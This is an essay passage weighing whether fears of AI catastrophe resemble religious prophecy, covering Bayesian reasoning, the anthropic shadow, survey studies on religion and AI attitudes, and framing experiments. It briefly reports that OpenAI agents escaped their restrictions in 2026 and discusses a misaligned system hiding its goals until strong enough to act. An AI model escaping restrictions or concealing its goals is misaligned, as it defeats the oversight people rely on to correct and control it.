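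That is a good reason not to treat 0% as the final estimate, but the inside view still needs scrutiny. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. In his view, the two approaches differ in degree, and what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" are abstractions too, and one can ask how accurate earlier forecasts based on them were.

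People use the term "outside view" for almost anything that isn't a detailed model. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, collected examples and guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One of his examples is the "anti-weirdness heuristic", the feeling that an idea is suspect because it sounds like science fiction or "doomsday cult material". He thinks this feeling has its uses, but that people shouldn't trust it more because it shares a name with a method that researchers have tested.

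Briggs names a reference class, so he isn't merely reacting to weirdness. But he doesn't list its cases or give a rule for deciding what belongs in it. By Kokotajlo's standards, his comparison is therefore an analogy, which is like a reference class with a smaller sample and weaker similarities.

### What the resemblance adds

Even without a proper reference class, a messianic form could be a sign that a warning is false, like bad spelling in an email that claims to come from a bank. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the form appears in false warnings compared with true ones.

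Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a warning is true. Suppose also that 60% of true warnings on such a scale have a messianic form, and 80% of false ones do. These figures are again illustrative. By Bayes' rule, once you notice the form, the probability that the warning is true becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%.

The resemblance to religion has lowered your estimate, but not by much. If such resemblance were equally common in true and false warnings, the estimate would stay at 10%. To lower the estimate to 1%, the resemblance would have to be 11 times as common in false warnings as in true ones.

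It's hard to see why the ratio would be that extreme. If something far more capable than people were coming at an unknown date, and preparing for it mattered, anyone giving an honest warning would have to say all of this and would sound rather like Briggs's man. People also put true information into familiar stories. The commenter who asked how many independent messianic claims there have been also suggested that AI might be a real danger that people are forcing into a Christian format, and Briggs later called this an underrated response.

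On that reading, the resemblance is a reason to doubt particular details. The messianic version of the claim ends in either heaven or ruin, with no mediocre futures in between. It also tends to feature a single being that arrives at a single moment. Every added detail makes a story less probable, but it can make the story sound more convincing. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky gave Horgan an example from a 1982 forecasting congress. One group of experts estimated the probability of a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Another group gave a higher probability to the same breakdown combined with a Russian invasion of Poland, which can't be more likely than the breakdown alone.

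Someone who arrived at a 1% estimate from the track record of messianic claims has already taken the resemblance into account by choosing that record. Lowering the estimate again because the claim sounds messianic would count the same evidence twice.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Critics sometimes argue that people believe in AI risk because of their religious heritage, so the belief must be unfounded. This is an example of the *genetic fallacy*, a term coined by the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel for judging a belief merely by how it originated. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) illustrates it with the smoking ban in Nazi Germany. This history does not discredit smoking bans, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and people would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed. Similarly,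 even if everyone who worried about AI had grown up reading the Book of Revelation, the goals of an AI system would still depend on how its makers trained it.

But the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't work out the best move themselves trust the computer's choice because they know how the program searches for moves. If they learned that it had been picking moves at random, they would be right to stop trusting it.

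In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes a more general case, in which people infer that a belief is likely true from the best explanation of why it is held. For example, someone might say that many AI researchers fear extinction, and that the best explanation is that they have noticed something dangerous. A critic can fairly reply that a culture full of apocalyptic stories would explain the fear just as well. This reply weakens the argument from what researchers believe, but it doesn't affect an argument about how AI systems work.

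A commenter on Briggs's post made the same distinction with a story about the weather. In the story, the world's most optimistic man tells you that it's a lovely day. His optimism is a good reason to doubt him if you are indoors with the curtains closed, but it doesn't matter if you are standing outside in the sunshine.

Yudkowsky took a harder line when Horgan, a science journalist, asked him about calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. He replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people", which "never works". He argued that some people will be escapist whatever the truth about computer science, so finding escapists among the believers is only weak evidence. He added that belief in closet goblins may be childish, but you find out whether there are any by looking in the closet.

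"Never" is too strong, as his own chess example shows. Nobody can yet check whether the danger from AI is real, and forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction depend heavily on their own judgement. If apocalyptic stories have shaped that judgement, the estimates deserve less trust, but the premises behind them still need a separate answer.

### Warnings that nobody could see come true

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. People who look back will therefore find only failed warnings, whether the danger was imaginary or they were extremely lucky. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that no one could observe the *anthropic shadow*, and argued that they lead people to underestimate the risk of such disasters. If they are right, the failure of every past prediction of extinction would be much less reassuring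 than it seems.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the record of past dangerous events is a reliable guide to their true rate. Thomas accepts that, in histories where life survived, the record tends to show fewer dangerous events than the true rate would suggest. But Thomas argues that long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

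A simple example with equal numbers of two kinds of planet shows why survival is informative. On the dangerous kind, the inhabitants have a 50% chance of dying out each century, and on the safe kind they have a 1% chance. After ten centuries, about one in a thousand dangerous planets still has inhabitants, compared with 90% of the safe ones. Every past extinction warning on the inhabited planets was wrong, but more than 99.8% of those planets are the safe kind.

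This answers the claim that survivors can learn nothing from having survived. But it doesn't help Briggs much, because Thomas is writing about hazards such as asteroids, which have threatened life throughout its history. Thomas also points out that we have little evidence about novel catastrophes caused by new technology. We can learn little about what a superintelligence would do from thousands of years without one.

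Survivor selection doesn't explain away most failed prophecies, because some people would have survived to see them fulfilled. If the flood that Dorothy Martin predicted for December 1954 had devastated North America, people elsewhere would have noticed. Messianic claims usually promise that somebody will survive to enjoy the new world.

### Distrusting a convincing argument

A person can reject a strong argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. Another commenter on Briggs's post, who works on AI safety, used the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for the state of someone who has heard many convincing arguments that turned out to be false, or equally convincing arguments for both sides. For such a person, how convincing an argument sounds is hardly evidence of whether it is true. If 90% of true arguments and 80% of false ones sound convincing to you, finding an argument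 convincing should raise your estimate that it is true from 10% to only about 11%. Briggs said the comment expressed some of his ideas better than he had.

The attitude protects people from cults and swindlers, but if they had applied it to everything strange, they would also have rejected the idea that germs cause disease. The commenter defends his own career by arguing that people who work on AI risk reason more carefully than most millenarians, because they practise forecasting and invite criticism. That may be true, but members of almost any movement would say something similar, so outsiders need evidence they can check, such as scored predictions.

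Briggs also doesn't accept the worry of experts within the community as a reason to change his mind, because relying on them seems circular to him. An anonymous commenter had asked many effective altruists why they took AI risk so seriously, and reported that one of the first reasons they gave was that a lot of smart people were very worried about it. If 50 people hold a view because they trust the same five, there are only five opinions to count. If the five are also reassured that the 50 agree with them, they may become more confident without anyone learning anything new. People who find the argument weak are also less likely to join the community or stay in it, so surveys of its members will undercount them.

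If five people are deferring to one another, their agreement shouldn't be counted as five independent judgments, but the circularity doesn't show whether what they originally noticed was right. One commenter recommended writing the argument out step by step and marking each step that rests on somebody's authority. This exposes steps justified only by "because Nick Bostrom says so" and shows which expert's mistakes you would repeat.

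For those steps, a person's record matters. Shariatmadari notes that Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Anyone who relies on his sense of when disaster will strike should take that into account. But Shariatmadari also says that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and "still be right".

### The comparison with climate warnings

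In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies tries to show why some warnings of disaster deserve more trust than others. The essay compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers by whether they use a method that tends to find the truth and whether their past predictions came true. It argues against the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 10% from misaligned AI and about 0.1% from climate change.

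Climate scientists do well on both points. In a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. AI researchers had a history of disappointment. In 1973, James Lighthill reported that the high hopes of the 1950s and 1960s had come to little. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and cost $850 million, ended in disappointment in 1992. The student attributes this overconfidence to the religious narratives that Geraci found in books about AI. The student concludes that effective altruists should rank climate change above AI alignment, but accepts that AI poses a real risk.

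Several readers pointed out that the comparison isn't quite fair. The climate models predicted temperatures, and few climate scientists predict human extinction, whereas the AI claim is about catastrophe. A reader who had worked on climate policy for almost ten years added that environmentalism also has a strong apocalyptic streak. If that doesn't discredit the climate models, a similar streak shouldn't discredit measurements of AI progress. The student replied that climate change is gradual and already visible, while religious and AI apocalypses are sudden. But disaster could also come from gradually losing control to AI, and the student's own final section describes something close to that.

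The essay's strongest argument does not depend on religion. A poor record of prediction is a reason for doubt whether or not the forecasters sound like prophets, and a better record should reduce that doubt. When a reader mentioned recent cases in which AI had improved faster than forecasters expected, the student agreed that they made the risk somewhat more credible. The student also said that the existence of a contained general AI would justify ranking AI above climate change, even more so if it had almost escaped.

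According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, OpenAI agents escaped their restrictions in 2026. People can dispute whether those agents count as general AI, but the student's test is no longer hypothetical.

### The inside view in late 2026

People who prefer the inside view try to work out what would cause a disaster and check each step. Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan contains a model of one such step. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size *d* to itself, which lets it find a further improvement of size *kd*, then one of size *k*²*d*, and so on. If *k* is less than one, the improvements shrink and their total approaches *d*/(1 − *k*), which is only twice the first improvement when *k* = 0.5. If *k* stays above one, each improvement is larger than the last. With *k* = 1.1, the total after 50 rounds is more than 1,100 times the first improvement.

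Whether *k* is above or below one depends on algorithms, hardware and research, not on the religious habits of the people asking. Yudkowsky thought *k* could stay above one for a long time, partly because progress in computer chess didn't slow down once programs passed human level. Chess is limited evidence, because a chess program can test an idea by playing another game, while an AI researcher may need weeks of expensive computing.

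A commenter on Briggs's post asked what you should think if the man in the story could show that praying to the approaching god already worked, that people had made billions of dollars from it, and that the prayers were becoming easier and more effective. That described AI fairly well in 2022 and describes it much better now. A mathematician working with an AI system produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No messianic movement could point to anything similar. This progress makes it much harder to group superintelligence with predictions about technology that is nowhere near existing, and it counts against the old assumption that AI researchers always promise too much.

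It gives less support to the rest of the argument. People who expect AI to cure every disease also predicted rapid progress, so the progress can't show which of the two groups is right about what comes next. According to a Lawfare review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's thesis depends on three questions it doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overpower people, and what happens in the years before anyone builds a superhuman system. A proof in number theory doesn't answer any of them. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents is relevant to the first because it shows that training and restrictions can fail in practice, but the agents did not come close to overpowering people.

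Sceptics also complain that the inside view can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to respond to, and treat the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as the nearest thing to one. The complaint is fair for the final step, since nobody can test human extinction by experiment. Earlier steps are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether AI speeds up the work of building better AI, and whether methods that keep today's models under control still work on more capable ones. Unlike most prophets, people who hold the inside view would have to lower their estimates if *k* turned out to be well below one, or if alignment became easier as models improved.

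## How religious and end-of-world beliefs shape perceived AI risk

People's religion might affect how dangerous they think AI is. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked people how they expect the world to end and compared the answers with their reactions to global threats. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, then surveyed 1,409 Americans. They preregistered the survey, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The respondents were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

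### Five dimensions of the end

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains why Billet's team wanted more detail. Some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others have waited passively, so expecting the end soon doesn't tell you what a person will do about it. The team used the pilot studies to develop a questionnaire with 25 items that measures five dimensions:

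1. *Perceived closeness* is how soon a person expects the end.
2. *Anthropogenic causality* is how far they think humans will cause it.
3. *Theogenic causality* is how far they think God or other supernatural forces will cause it.
4. *Personal control* is how much influence they think they have over it.
5. *Emotional valence* is whether they think the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone within ten years would score high on closeness and human causes, and low on divine causes and valence. Someone who expects Christ to return within ten years might score just as high on closeness but differ on most of the rest. A survey that measured only timing would group these two people together.

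*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. In an older Pew Research Center poll, about four in ten said that the end times had already begun, but this is a different belief, since a person can hold it and still expect to die before the end times are over.

Billet told DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean that civilisation will collapse or change completely, or that something like a comet will destroy the Earth. Some expect a utopia to follow. So neither figure is the share of Americans who expect human extinction.

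The religious groups differed most over God's role in the end of the world. Evangelicals and Muslims tended to expect a divine cause and to see the end as leading to something better, while non-religious people tended to expect neither. Most people in every group thought humans would play a role. Younger people generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs than older ones, but UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that these beliefs stayed stable or increased with age among evangelicals and Muslims.

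### Which beliefs go with higher perceived risk

The researchers then asked about real dangers. They randomly assigned each person to one of five categories of global risk taken from the World Economic Forum: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People in the technological group read about AI and disinformation. Everyone rated how severe their assigned risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

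People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and supported extreme action more strongly. The same was true of people who thought humans would cause the end, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. The first finding contradicts the idea that people who expect the world to end soon stop caring about the future.

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These relationships are fairly strong for a survey of this kind. StudyFinds misleadingly compares them with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism, which is how much of the variation in *end-of-world beliefs* conservatism explained, not how much of the variation in perceived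 risk.

UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes people who believe God controls the end of the world as less likely to support "preventive measures", but the survey asked about measures far more drastic than most prevention. A person could hold this belief, oppose drastic steps such as martial law, and still want companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study, describes the evidence on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes as mixed. In one study it discusses, young evangelical students saw the apocalypse more as a chance for renewal than as outright destruction. Torres (2017) cites a survey in which 11% of Americans said there was no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was coming anyway.

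Torres also mentions fringe Christian groups that think AI may be a form of the Antichrist. Their members could be terrified of AI but see no point in regulating it, because they believe its arrival was prophesied and nobody can stop it.

### People who welcome the end

People who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of global risks, as one might expect, but they also supported extreme action against those risks more strongly. The researchers found this puzzling. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or a general tendency to believe in conspiracies could explain it, and the result stayed the same.

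The greater tolerance is easier to explain. Billet suggested to DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe that their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reports something similar. In two studies, people who firmly believed that the soul is immortal were less inclined to reject an article forecasting human extinction. But in three further studies, believers became more resistant to such predictions after thinking about *symbolic immortality*, or living on through, for example, children or lasting work.

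The particular actions in question may explain why people who welcome the end of the world support extreme action. Overthrowing the social order makes more sense as a way to get rid of a world you dislike than as a way to protect the world from a pandemic, and revolutionaries with messianic hopes wanted to get rid of the world they lived in. If this explanation is right, people who welcome the end should support overthrowing the government much more than spending 10% of GDP. Separate results for each action would show whether they do.

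Another possibility is that these people think a good outcome has to be earned. Someone who hopes AI will end disease and ageing might support enormous spending on alignment because a disaster along the way would prevent that. Alternatively, some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which could raise their scores for belief in a good ending, tolerance of risk and support for extreme action all at once.

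### How much of this is about AI

Each person answered about only one of the five categories, so roughly 280 people answered about technology, or fewer than 50 per religious group if the groups were equal in size. A correlation based on 280 people has a margin of error of about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.05 for the whole sample. The main findings concern global risks in general, and the pattern for technology could be different. Even a result for technology alone would combine AI with disinformation, which worries many people who have never thought about superintelligence.

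The survey also can't show that end-of-world beliefs change how people see risks. The influence could easily run the other way for AI. Someone who became alarmed about AI in 2025 might therefore conclude that humans were about to end the world, and would then score high on both closeness and human causes. Some underlying trait might also produce both the belief and the alarm, although Petrova reports that the results held up after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism.

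All participants lived in the United States or Canada, and the religious ones belonged to the three Abrahamic faiths. People raised in traditions that see time as a cycle may understand the end of the world differently.

### Are religious people more afraid of AI?

Most religious people don't expect the world to end soon, so their general attitude to AI is a separate question. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes in two surveys. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second measured how far 411 Americans saw AI as a threat. All of them were religious, so it compared more devout people with less devout ones, not believers with atheists.

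The American survey also examined three possible *mediators*, factors that might explain why two things go together: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his own image, and an aversion to "playing God". The belief about creation could make a machine that imitates humans seem like a trespass, while the aversion is a feeling that people shouldn't tamper with some parts of nature. The researchers concluded that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may shape the relationship. Someone could object to building AI on such moral or religious grounds and still think it will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone's survival.

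Kozak and Fel (2024) found the opposite pattern in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a survey of 2,098 students in Poland and the United Kingdom. They asked about handing six jobs to AI, including medical care, driving, childcare and legal work, and added up the answers to give a trust score from 6 to 30. Students who practised their religion regularly averaged 14.2, against 11.7 for those who didn't practise. Both averages are well below the scale's midpoint of 18, so both groups tended to distrust AI, though the practising students distrusted it less. Religious practice explained only about 3% of the variation in trust.

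*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people were more open to moral advice from chatbots, as predicted. In two preregistered studies with 695 Americans, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Correlations with self-rated religiosity were somewhat weaker, at 0.21 and 0.27.

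Zheng and colleagues expected this partly because chatbots have some of the qualities of a god, such as being available day and night for a private conversation. But the main explanation was that religious people asked for moral advice more often in general, even when religious sources and AI weren't counted. This habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each.

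Religious people were also slightly more likely to see chatbots as humanlike, but this explained almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Believers don't seem to have turned to chatbots for lack of anyone else to ask, since the link was stronger among people with better access to other sources of advice.

Part of the link may come from the format of the questions. People reported how often they prayed, consulted others and consulted chatbots on the same seven-point scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". Anyone who tends to pick high numbers would therefore seem both devout and eager for advice, including from chatbots.

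| Study | Participants | What went with being more religious |
|---|---|---|
| *God or the Machine?* | 1,021 Chileans | More anxiety about AI |
| *God or the Machine?* | 411 religious Americans | A stronger view of AI as a threat |
| Kozak and Fel | 2,098 students in Poland and the UK | More trust in AI to do certain jobs |
| Zheng and colleagues | 695 Americans | More use of chatbots for moral advice |

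These results don't necessarily conflict, because anxiety, trust and use are different things and the studies covered different countries and age groups. A churchgoer might ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother and still fear where the technology is heading. The last two rows don't show that religious people worry less about extinction, because being willing to let AI drive a car doesn't imply any view about superintelligence.

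Findings on emotion are also mixed, and don't support a general claim that religious people either fear or trust AI. Kozak and Fel cite earlier research in which religious people more often reported anger or fear towards AI, and another study in which more religious members of historically dominant Christian churches were less anxious about it. In a later paper, Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most intense and varied feelings.

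### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of religion on attitudes to AI from the reverse effect, which may also occur: Jackson and colleagues found that reading about AI lowered people's religious conviction. An experiment can separate the two by prompting a random subset of participants to think about God.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations and relied less on those of humans. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. According to an announcement from the AAU, an association of American universities, Cutright got the idea when it struck her that AI and technology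 are "similar in a lot of ways to religion".

However, the explanation she and Karataş proposed doesn't depend on that similarity. They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so weakens their preference for human advice over AI advice. They also tested whether people accept AI because it is as mysterious as God, and found no support for this.

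Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five original online experiments and found no statistically significant effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 among the results. With a correlation of 0.03, a randomly chosen person who had thought about God would be more open to AI advice than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

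Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they can't tell why the original effects failed to appear. They concluded that the evidence was less compelling than the original paper had suggested. The original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, proposed in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the effect depends on whether participants properly follow the instructions for thinking about God and on what they already think of AI.

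Either explanation could be true. People who are already comfortable with AI have less resistance for a reminder of God to reduce, and a reminder can't work on people who ignore it. But researchers can nearly always find some difference between two studies after one of them fails, so these explanations need a separate test. Researchers could recruit people who distrust AI and preregister the prediction that the effect will appear among them. Dropping everyone who ignored the instructions would be a worse test, because people who think hard about God when asked are probably more religious to begin with, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

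FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?* records two failed replications, and no successful ones, of a related study in which reminders of God made people take more risks. These failures don't show that such reminders never affect anyone, but they make it less surprising that the original result on AI advice did not hold up.

Karataş and Cutright also had data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments. They consider these data consistent with their experiments, and the replications did not cover them. But the data describe everyday behavior, without random assignment, so they have the same weakness as the surveys. For now there is no good evidence that reminding people of God changes how they see AI.

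### AI as a hidden enemy

Fear of AI can also take a political form, the belief that a hostile power is already acting in secret. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied conspiracy theories in which governments and corporations secretly use AI to control people, and others in which the AI itself is the conspirator.

In their first study, 300 Americans rated ten such statements, five of each kind. Belief in one kind correlated strongly with belief in the other (0.78), so Zhao and colleagues treated them as a single belief. That may go slightly too far, since the answers fitted a single belief poorly on one of their three measures. Still, the correlation suggests that many people don't sharply distinguish an evil machine from evil people using one. Quinnipiac's poll made respondents choose between humans using AI to do harm and AI agents doing it by themselves,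 which may have hidden how many feared both.

People tended to believe more in conspiracies if they thought AI could act without human help (a correlation of 0.32), and less if they thought its interests matched those of humans (−0.19). Their belief in conspiracies was not clearly related to how intelligent they considered AI.

The next three studies were experiments, so they can show cause and effect. Participants read about an imaginary AI, either a shopping assistant called ShopWise or a banking chatbot called ChatBanker. The researchers varied whether it needed input from its users, and whether it served the users' interests or those of the company behind it. Average agreement with conspiracy statements about the product, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

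| Experiment | Needs user input | Acts by itself | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, US | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, US | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Independence and conflicting interests each raised suspicion by half a point to a point. All the averages stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4, so even the most suspicious groups leaned towards disagreeing. Americans believed in the conspiracies more than Chinese participants did, but whose interests the AI served made a bigger difference in China.

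Some of this suspicion is reasonable. If you learn that a shopping app works for its developers and acts without asking you, it makes sense to wonder what it does with your data. One statement in the first study was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, and a person could agree with much of that after reading the news.

The two features that raised suspicion also appear in the case for AI risk, whose second and third premises are that AI will pursue goals on its own initiative and that those goals will differ from ours. People who warn about misaligned AI may therefore attract listeners who already believe in a conspiracy, and critics may mistake the warning for a conspiracy theory. Part of the warning does sound like one, because a misaligned system might hide its goals until it was strong enough to act on them. But believers in the conspiracy think AI is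 already secretly controlling people, or helping the authorities do so. The case for AI risk is about what future systems might do, and it would hold even if every government and company involved were honest.

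## What experiments show about framing AI risk

Surveys have linked expecting the end of the world with seeing global dangers as more severe, but they can't show whether describing AI differently would change anyone's mind. Researchers can test that with a framing experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in age, politics and earlier fear of AI, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the texts.

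The questions can measure four different outcomes:

1. *Perceived likelihood* is how probable people think a catastrophe is.
2. *Worry* is how much the prospect troubles them.
3. *Policy support* is whether they favour, say, a regulator for AI or a pause in its development.
4. *Willingness to act* is whether they would sign a petition or contact a politician.

A text can change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone who comes to think extinction is likely may also decide that no law could prevent it, and so do nothing.

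Researchers often measure the size of an effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With a *d* of 0.2, a randomly chosen reader of the text with the higher average score would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 56% of the time.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change opinions about policy comes from research on crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people what they would do about a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading, and to capture the beast and then kill or cage it.

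In an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 485 students read one of two versions of a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Both versions gave the same crime figures, but calling crime a beast led students to suggest punishment more often, while calling it a virus led them to suggest social reform more often. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that a single metaphor could make a bigger difference than whether a student was a Democrat or a Republican.

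In later experiments in the series, changing one word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the effect if it came in the first sentence. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" before they read a text without the metaphor made no difference, so having the word in mind didn't explain the result. Putting the metaphor in the last sentence had no effect either, which suggests that people use an early metaphor to interpret what comes after it. Most readers said the crime statistics had influenced them. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

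Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), however, found no effect of the metaphor in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, which added a version that called crime simply a "problem". The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect. Of those who read about a beast, 53% made an enforcement measure their first choice, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem. Allowing for chance, these figures are consistent with an advantage of up to about five percentage points for the beast over the virus, but not with a large one.

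Two of these experiments also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. Whichever version they read, support for enforcement rose afterwards, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 2. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime makes people favour enforcement more. But the first question was about major cities in general and the second was about the city in the text, so some of the rise may come from the difference between the questions.

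Thibodeau and Boroditsky later reported replicating their results in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They compared the new results with their data from 2008 to 2011 and noted that public opinion on an issue like crime can shift over time. The beast and virus metaphors may therefore have influenced some audiences and not others, and an effect that varies in this way would be a weak basis for predictions about AI.

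However, a broader review, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), found that metaphors influenced political beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical descriptions did. It combined 91 experimental results from a total of 34,783 people. The effect was larger when the metaphor organised the whole message than when it appeared only in the choice of words. For example, a report can treat an election as a race by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls, without using the word "race".

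Such a report also contains different facts from a report about the candidates' policies, so some of the larger effect may come from those facts rather than the metaphor. Experiments on AI framing have the same problem, because an article that compares AI to a conqueror will probably also contain more information about conquest.

### Humanlike wording and alarming content

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of the effect of wording alone. Four groups of Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products, written with or without humanlike language. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read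 a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. The study had 815 participants after excluding people who failed a reading test.

A *Bayes factor* measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI, the Bayes factors favoured the hypothesis that humanlike wording made no difference. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

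The Doomsday packet had much clearer effects. People who read it saw AI's impact on society as less positive (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (with a factor of about 37). But the result for losing control was inconclusive even after people read about catastrophe, so the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a wording effect on that outcome either. Hou and colleagues also used different questions about control before and after the reading, always in the same order, and only 97 people read the Doomsday packet.

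An experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 also varied the content. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a second read one on its risks, and a third read only a definition. The article about risks changed opinions more than the article about benefits. On seven-point scales, it lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points but didn't reduce support for regulation.

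The bad news was mostly about jobs, surveillance, errors and unfeeling robots, so these results are weak evidence about framing extinction risk. The groups also may not have been fully comparable, because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed impatient readers from the two article groups, which ended with 829 and 877 people, but not from the third, which had 1,330.

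In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, a single sentence about AI's dangers or benefits had much less effect on support for developing AI. Support was 58% among people who read no message, 55% among those who read that AI could "spell the end of humanity," and 59% among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even if they persuade people, because they draw attention away from what AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect versions of this argument from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, an editorial in *Nature* and others. They reconstruct it in two steps:

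1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, and turns companies and politicians towards future dangers.
2. If it does all this, it distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

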